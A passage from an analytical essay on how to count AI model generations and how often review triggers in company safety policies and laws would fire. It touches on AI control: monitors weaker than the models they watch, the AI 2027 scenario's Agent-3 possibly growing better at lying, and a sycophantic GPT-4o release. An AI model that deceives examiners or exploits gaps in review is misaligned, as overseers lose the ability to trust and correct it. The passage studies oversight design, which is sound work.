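| R1, updated | May 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 142.0 | No |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 138.8 | No |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 146.5 | No |
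| V4-Pro | April 2026 | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 149.2 | Probably |
| V4-Pro, updated | August 2026 | not given | 155.2 | Probably not |

Epoch AI's compute estimates fit this history. They rise from V3 to V3.1 to V3.2, as they should when a company keeps training the same network. V4 came in two sizes, and the estimate for the smaller one, V4-Flash, is $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is less than V3's. A network's accumulated training compute can't fall, so if the estimates are right, V4-Flash must have started from new weights. V4-Pro used almost three times as much compute as V3 and came out on the same day as V4-Flash, so it was probably trained from new weights too. (V3.1's index score comes from an earlier edition than the others.)

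DeepSeek produced one new generation in 16 months if V4 is counted once, but most of the improvement came before V4. The index score rose 13.4 points from V3 to V3.2, which share a pretrained network, and only 2.8 points from V3.2 to V4-Pro. R1, released 25 days after V3, accounted for 6.6 of the 13.4 points. After its release, V4-Pro gained 5.9 points in under four months, presumably through more post-training. Someone who tested only the first model from each new pretraining run, V3 and V4, would have missed R1.

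### OpenAI's fresh runs

OpenAI has disclosed less. GPT-4.5 had its own pretraining run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was aiming for another 10x jump and needed more compute than one cluster could supply, so it trained across several. If each whole GPT number stands for a 100x jump in compute, a 10x jump is half a number on a logarithmic scale, which matches the name GPT-4.5.

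GPT-5.5 probably came from another new pretraining run. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model, then code-named Spud, as "a new base, as a new pre-train", according to *GPT 6*. OpenAI released it seven weeks after GPT-5.4, so a pretraining run of the usual three months must have started before GPT-5.4 came out.

Astra may be a third. OpenAI said it built Astra in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A "training run" could include reinforcement learning on older weights, so this is weaker evidence than Brockman's remark. OpenAI also said Astra was its first model whose training other models significantly helped to supervise. That makes it an early example of the chain that takeoff forecasts assume, although people were still involved.

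OpenAI hasn't made clear whether GPT-5 and the versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 share a pretrained network, or whether GPT-5.6 had a new one. The number of new networks after GPT-4 is therefore at least two, and probably at least three. Counting from GPT-4, the three likely new networks were released at intervals of 23, 14 and 4 months. A single undisclosed pretraining run in either of the first two intervals would change this apparent sharp acceleration. The intervals are between release dates because OpenAI hasn't said when the runs started.

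### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. That is about three times as much as GPT-4 took. The usual hundredfold increase would have brought pretraining to about $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to Transformer.

The reason is that post-training became more effective. According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million and $2 million. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale post-training, so that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining and cost far less. With the new techniques, $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pretraining could match GPT-4.5.

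OpenAI could have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the chips for experiments and the high-quality training data. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly in its training environments, which takes more computing power with a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Yet GPT-4.5 scores three points higher on the index, so an overall score can miss the weakness that mattered most to the company.

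These estimates cover the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to about 9 billion in 2025.

Developers couldn't keep making these gains with so little compute for long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it after that would greatly increase total compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra fits this, though the company gave no figure in FLOP.

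Even a published figure for GPT-5's training compute might not settle the matter. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If so, GPT-5's total could be much higher.

### Equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers disclose too little about compute for anyone to apply the effective-compute rule directly to these models. The nearest substitute is a fixed gap in measured capability, as Ho and colleagues suggest. Their benchmark scale grew into Epoch AI's index, which now draws on over 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models.

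GPT-4 scores 126.2 in the September edition, and Epoch AI has since put GPT-6 Astra at 167. The score rose 23.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The second gain was about 70% as large as the first and took 45% as long. Gains between whole-number versions also vary in size for other developers.

| Change of whole number | Months between releases | Gain in index points |
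|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4-Pro | 16 | 16.1 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 5 | 7.8 |

Neither GPT-5 nor Astra was such a big jump over the model just before it. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, released two months earlier, and Astra scored about six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra also took about half as long per task as Sol.

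Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Other models improved by only 6 points a year. Extending the faster trend to 3 September 2026 gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score of 167 is close to that projection, so its new number doesn't mark a break in the trend.

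Counting a new generation for every ten points since GPT-4 gives four generations in the window. The first models to cross each threshold were o1-mini in September 2024, o3 in April 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and Astra. The intervals are 18, 7, 10 and 7 months. GPT-5.3 Codex cleared the third threshold by only 0.03 points. If it had scored slightly lower, the first model to cross would have been GPT-5.4 Pro a month later.

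Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency corresponds to 6.5 index points. By that conversion, the 41 points from GPT-4 to Astra equal a gain of about 530x in effective compute, which is 2.7 generations at 10x each, or 1.4 at 100x. A 10x generation took 18 months at the average pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 11 months at the average pace between GPT-5 and Astra. These figures are uncertain because the conversion comes from a first-draft calibration and assumes that a point was worth the same in 2023 as in 2026.

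The index has other limits. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as it adds benchmarks and models, so past scores change. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in an earlier edition, but Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7 in September's. The 90% confidence intervals for recent models extend about three points on either side, which is large compared with a ten-point step. The index has no scores for models from before 2023, so it can't be used to compare the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with later ones. Epoch AI has compared these jumps using the benchmarks that mattered in each period, and it found dramatic improvements both times.

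### Doublings of METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) estimates 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. That is a little under six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025.

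There is no such figure for Astra. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. METR added this warning on 8 May 2026, together with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is about eight doublings above GPT-4, so the tasks can't reliably measure a ninth doubling.

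The published growth rates suggest that Astra is at or beyond this limit. METR's doubling time is 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Extending GPT-5's 214 minutes by 13 months gives about 14 hours at the first rate, 28 at the second and 77 at the third. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-6 therefore amounted to two, three or more than four doublings, depending on the trend used, and METR's current tasks can't show which is right.

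The choice of tasks also affects the measured increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With METR's earlier set, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 138 minutes. Moving to the new set lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which increased the number of doublings between the same two models from 4.7 to 5.9. METR thinks the new set is better overall, but it measures a slightly different mix of difficulties.

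Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the others. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is about two doublings wide. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but hardly affected the long-run trend. Poleg, who charts METR's later results file on his website, reports doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

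A time horizon doesn't guarantee success on tasks of that length. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people with little background on the task, such as new hires, and METR chose tasks that a computer can grade automatically. A doubling of the horizon on these tasks may mean a smaller improvement on messier work.

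### How often the leader changed

Another way to count is to start a new generation whenever a model takes first place on the index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4 through June 2026, which stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Adding Astra brings the count to 18.

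The time between new leaders got much shorter after GPT-4 and has changed less since. The six leaders from Claude 3 Opus to o1 held first place for 65 days on average, and the next ten for 44. Claude Fable 5 then took first place on 9 June 2026 and still held it when Epoch AI's data ended on 1 September, 84 days later, the longest lead since o1's.

Many of these changes were tiny. Any higher score counts, even if the gap is well within the margin of error, so GPT-5 Pro became a new leader by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points. If each new leader had to beat the last one counted by at least two points, there would be nine leaders through June instead of 17. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent jumps as faster but smaller. They are smaller than the jumps for o1-mini and o1, which each gained more than six points. But the jumps since o1 have averaged 1.8 points, which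 is more than the roughly one point each in early 2024.

This count also mixes companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro as the leading model, but GPT-5 Pro presumably was not used to build it. Takeoff forecasts depend on a sequence in which each model helps build the next, and a list of leaders from rival companies is not that kind of sequence.

### Tiers and weight updates

No AI had reached even the first tier on the forecasters' lists by September 2026. The AI Futures Project's August estimates still put the Automated Coder well in the future. OpenAI's own milestone, the research intern, came days after Astra's release. Under the capability-tier rule, there were therefore no new generations in the 42 months in which the best model's index score rose by 41 points.

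Under the weight-update rule, the exact number is unknown because developers don't announce every update, but published versions give a minimum. Epoch AI's table lists 41 OpenAI models released after GPT-4 and before Astra, including smaller models and dated updates to old ones. Five are "Pro" versions, which may use the same weights as the standard model and more compute for each answer. Leaving those out and adding Astra gives 37 versions, or an average of one every 34 days. The average interval barely changed, from 35 days up to GPT-5 to 33 days afterwards.

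New version numbers, by contrast, went from about one every ten months to one every eight weeks. OpenAI gave more of its models new numbers without publishing models any faster, and it has kept numbering them this way since. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

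### Counts and intervals

All rows cover the 42 months from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra unless they give other dates.

| What starts a generation | New generations | Mean interval | How the interval changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pretraining run, OpenAI | At least 2, probably at least 3 | At most 21 months, or 14 if there were 3 | Unknown |
| Fresh pretraining run, DeepSeek, December 2024 to April 2026 | 1 | 16 months | Only one interval |
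| Effective compute, 10x step, converted from the index | 2 complete (2.7) | 15 months | 18 months before GPT-5, 11 after |
| Ten points on the index | 4 | 10 months | 18, 7, 10 and 7 months |
| Doubling of METR's horizon, to November 2025 | 6 complete (6.5) | 5 months | 5.7 months up to February 2025, 3.7 after |
| Forecasters' capability tier | 0 | None | None |
| Weight update, published OpenAI versions only | At least 37 | At most 5 weeks | Almost none |
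| New whole GPT number | 2 | 21 months | 29 months, then 13 |
| Any new GPT number | 10 | 4 months | 10 months before GPT-5, 8 weeks after |
| New leader on the index | 18 | 10 weeks | 50 weeks for GPT-4, then 9, then 6, then at least 12 |

Of the four rules, only the effective-compute rule gives intervals that clearly shortened, whether one converts the index into compute or counts equal steps in capability. Most of the shortening on the index came from a single change in pace, from 6 points a year to 14, which cut the time for a ten-point step from 20 months to less than nine. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line, so each step has taken about as long as the one before. METR's doublings did get faster after early 2025, but that result depends on long tasks, for which METR has the least data.

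## Review time per generation and the rules that trigger a new check

People mostly want a generation count for planning. Examiners need to know how many systems they will have to test, and safety researchers need to know how many times one system will pass its goals or faults to the next. Both calculations multiply a per-generation quantity by the number of generations, so both go wrong if the two figures use different definitions of a generation.

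### Six weeks per system

Suppose that examining a new AI system takes six weeks. This is plausible because Anthropic, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Examiners have 35 weeks in the AI 2027 window.

| What counts as a generation | New generations in 35 weeks | Weeks of review | Review teams needed, on average |
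|---|---|---|---|
| New name or capability tier | 2 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 100x effective compute | 3 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 10x effective compute | 6 | 36 | 1.0 |
| 4x effective compute | 11 | 66 | 1.9 |
| 2x effective compute | 22 | 132 | 3.8 |
| Daily weight update | 245 | 1,470 | 42 |

A company that promised to review every generation could need one team working a third of the time or 42 teams to review the same models, depending on what counts as a generation.

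The averages also leave out the timing of the steps, which bunch up towards the end of the window. Six 10x steps need 36 weeks of review in total, only a week more than the window, but a single team would overrun by much longer. It would finish reviewing the first system on 18 August, two days before the second was ready. It would finish the second on 1 October, when two more were already waiting, and the sixth on 17 March 2028, more than three months after superintelligence arrives in the story.

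Counting only named successors triggers too few checks. Examiners who tested Agent-3 in March and then waited for a new name would test nothing until September. In those six months, OpenBrain makes as much software progress as would ordinarily take 57 months. The schedule seems to have plenty of slack because reviews of Agent-4 and Agent-5 take 12 weeks, but it leaves out checks on the progress made between named models.

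Nobody can review every daily update, but a team could review the newest checkpoint every six weeks and complete five reviews in the window. Some results would become outdated much faster than others. If an ordinary year of software progress adds half an order of magnitude to effective compute and returns don't diminish, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold during a six-week review in March and about 750-fold during one that starts in early September.

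OpenBrain could keep the results current by stopping all progress during each review. The 35 weeks would then become 47 if it stopped at each named succession, 71 at each 10x step, and 101 at each 4x step.

Monitoring a system while it works avoids the problem of units, because it doesn't depend on where one generation ends. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, a share that needn't change if the weights change more often. One weakness is that the monitor may be less capable than the system it judges, as in AI 2027, where Agent-2 watches Agent-3 to keep the human monitors' workload manageable.

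### Faults that pass from one model to the next

OpenBrain uses each model to help align its successor, so a fault in one can reach all the later ones. Suppose each handover preserves some desired property, such as honesty towards the company's staff, with probability 0.95. If handovers are independent, the property survives $N$ of them with probability

$$P = 0.95^N.$$

That is 0.90 for two handovers, 0.74 for six, 0.57 for eleven and about 0.000004 for 245. The scenario would then look fairly safe if each model name counts as a generation, and hopeless if each daily update does.

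The error is to attach the same 5% risk to steps of very different sizes. If 5% is the right risk for the move from Agent-3 to Agent-4, the risk of a single day's training must be much smaller. To keep the total the same when 245 updates replace two handovers, the risk per update has to be

$$q = 1 - 0.95^{2/245} \approx 0.0004,$$

or about 0.04%. With that value, 245 updates preserve the property with probability 0.90, the same as before.

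Assigning the same risk to each day is an assumption. If the risk depends on how much the model improves, it should be higher in the autumn, when each update is much larger. Spreading the same total risk over the window's 157 months of ordinary progress gives about 0.009% a day in March and 0.11% a day in September. Nearly two-thirds of the risk then falls in the last two months, which a uniform daily figure would not show.

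Rescaling fails when the risk comes from particular events rather than gradual change. Agent-3's new ability to reason without text removes the readable record that researchers used to follow its predecessors' thinking. When Agent-4 redesigns itself as Agent-5, an AI takes over work that people used to direct. A company can't make either change safer by dividing the training around it into smaller updates. If two such events each carry a 5% risk, and the 245 ordinary updates together carry another 10%, the property survives with probability $0.90 \times 0.90$, or about 0.81, even if each daily update is split in half.

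Independence can also fail. Suppose a company runs the same tests on every update, and there is a 5% chance that those tests have a blind spot that lets a fault through early on. The property then survives with probability 0.95, whether there are two updates or 245. OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy was such a blind spot.

The formula also leaves out repair. If each daily update introduces a fault with probability 0.04%, and examiners find and fix faults after six weeks on average, the company has a faulty model about 1.7% of the time. Taking twelve weeks roughly doubles that. This is the most direct link between review time and inherited faults, but it applies only to faults that examiners can find. In the scenario, Agent-3 fabricates data less often as its honesty training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. OpenBrain's alignment checks on Agent-3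 are inconclusive, so nobody there could say whether 0.95 was the right figure, but the company starts using Agent-3 to align the next generation anyway.

### Anthropic's changing trigger

AI companies have already had to decide when a changed model needs new testing. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic was concerned that a model could pass a danger level between tests, because testing a half-trained model is slow. It therefore aimed to set its warning level a factor of six below the danger level.

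How long that buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 1.8-fold before the three-month clock triggers the next test. Even if the model crossed the warning level just after a test, a factor of 3.4 would remain at the next one, or about six months of growth. With progress ten times as fast, effective compute would grow fourfold in 22 days and trigger a test, leaving a factor of only 1.5, or six days of growth.

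Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024. According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company's most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and the longer interval would avoid rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, objected that the company now promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and argued that it should commit to one at least every six months. An Anthropic employee disputed the criticism in a comment.

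Under the 2025 version, Anthropic ran a full assessment if a model had gained fourfold in effective compute on risk-relevant tests, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It tracked those improvements by calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. The company official responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time. If none of these conditions applied, the model needed no further testing.

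The 2023 definition of effective compute included gains from better fine-tuning, but in 2025 Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining. If a company like OpenBrain stopped pretraining and improved one model through reinforcement learning, it might therefore never reach the fourfold trigger and would have to test only under the six-month rule. In the AI 2027 window, that would mean one test, on about 1 September, compared with about eleven if all gains in effective compute counted.

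Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new one. It adds a separate analysis in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
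- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic compares a new model with those it has already examined, so the trigger resembles the repaired weight-update rule, which counts accumulated change. But Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", so outsiders can't predict when a new model will require a check.

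A lot of progress can also happen in those 30 days. If Anthropic's deadline applied to Agent-4 and OpenBrain recognised the risk on 1 September, OpenBrain would have to publish by 1 October. With a multiplier of 50, it would have made four years of ordinary progress by then.

The same policy also counts in generations without defining them. One of its thresholds concerns AI progress at twice the usual rate, which is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. A footnote defines that period as "at least three model generations". Three whole-number steps as long as Anthropic's last two would take more than three and a half years, while three numbered releases might take less than one. If every numbered release counts as a generation, a short burst of progress would raise the baseline, and a company could then progress quickly without crossing the threshold.

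### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for a new check after a smaller increase in effective compute than Anthropic's policy did. OpenAI said it would run its evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The second condition covers changes of method that a compute measure could miss.

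OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on levels of capability. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a system that reaches High, and also during development if a system reaches Critical. Like the capability-tier rule, this gives a fixed list, so OpenAI can cross at most six thresholds, however many models it trains.

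OpenAI still has to test models to learn whether they have crossed a threshold. The 2025 framework covers each frontier model the company plans to release, and also smaller updates if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. That condition is partly circular, since OpenAI may need to test an update to discover such a rise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian news article relaying *Fortune*'s reporting. Nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update, although sycophancy wasn't a risk the framework tracked.

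In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This trigger would cover post-training, which the pretraining rule does not cover. It would also need a definition of a run, because Agent-2's training never finishes and so has no natural point at which to stop and write the documentation.

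OpenAI's most recent proposal returns to a continuous measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text (lower is better). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began resolving open mathematics problems is at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive and president endorsed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for shared thresholds.

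This resembles the effective-compute rule, and Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute with the same kind of prediction score. It also has the same gap, since Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A model like DeepSeek's R1 could therefore improve greatly without approaching a limit. Developers also use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

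In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions rely on warning thresholds that models are meant to reach well before they develop a dangerous capability.

InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a delay it said was unrelated to any safety incident. Tying a delay to pretraining follows the strictest counting rule. Under that rule, OpenBrain probably starts no pretraining run between March and November 2027, so it would not have to wait during that time.

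### What the laws count

Company policies like these became a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But the laws mostly don't use effective compute to decide when a model has changed.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This could affect companies like Cursor, which builds its coding agent on a model from Moonshot. The threshold works like an accumulated-change rule measured in training compute. Because it counts raw compute, the same improvement in the model is less likely to trigger it when the training method is more efficient.

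The guidelines treat the original developer differently, counting everything it does to a model after the large pretraining run as work on the same model, much as the pretraining rule does. The developer must still assess serious risks throughout the model's life. But under the guidelines, OpenBrain would probably have produced no new models in the 35 weeks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar wording. California doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, so each company in effect sets its own rule for which modified models need a new report.

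Under California's law, deploying a model means making it available to others. Agent-3-mini would therefore need a report, but Agent-4, which OpenBrain keeps in-house, would not. Separately, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### How often each trigger would fire

The table assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year in 2026, so progress at ten times that rate means a tenfold gain about every five weeks. For the California and New York laws, the table uses OpenAI's record since GPT-4, which averages 34 days between published versions and 14 months between likely fresh pretraining runs. It assumes that releases speed up with progress.

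| Trigger | Closest counting rule | Interval at the 2026 rate | Interval at ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: 4x effective compute, and every 3 months | Effective compute, plus a clock | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026: 4x, or 6 months of post-training gains | Effective compute, plus a clock | 6 months | 3 weeks, or 6 months without new pretraining |
| Anthropic, July 2026: regular report | None, only a clock | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 6 months |
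| Anthropic, July 2026: significantly more capable or riskier model | Accumulated change, by judgement | Not fixed | Not fixed, but shorter |
| OpenAI, 2023: 2x effective compute | Effective compute | 3.6 months | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 2025: High and Critical thresholds | Capability tier | At most 6 crossings in total | The same 6, sooner |
| OpenAI, 2026 proposal: next perplexity limit | Effective compute | 17 to 22 months | 7 to 10 weeks |
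| Google DeepMind, 2024: 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning | Effective compute, plus a clock | 3 months | 4 weeks |
| European Commission: a third of the original compute | Accumulated training compute | 33 days of training | 33 days of training |
| California and New York: substantial modification | The developer's choice | 5 weeks to 14 months | 3 days to 6 weeks |

The perplexity row also depends on OpenAI's model at 0.76 dating from about autumn 2026 and on the score continuing to fall at its average pace since GPT-4. The Commission's row also depends on the original training run lasting 100 days and on another company continuing to train the model on an equally large cluster. Faster software progress doesn't change the 33 days, but the model improves far more in that time.

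If effective compute is already growing about 50-fold a year, as Ho's estimate of software progress would imply, it quadruples in a little over four months. Anthropic's compute trigger from 2024 would then be reached before its six-month limit rather than after it.

As progress speeds up, triggers based on effective compute come more often, and examiners eventually can't keep up. At ten times the 2026 rate, a fourfold increase takes 22 days, but Anthropic allowed itself about a month to complete each assessment, so the next would fall due before the last was finished. A company could let assessments overlap, pause training, or make one assessment cover several models. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic already expects to analyse similar models together. That works only while the models are similar, and at ten times the 2026 rate, models a month of training apart would differ about sevenfold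 in effective compute.

If a new check is due every six months, examiners can always meet the deadline. But if AI progress were ten times as fast as in 2026, each report would have to cover five years' worth of progress at the 2026 rate.
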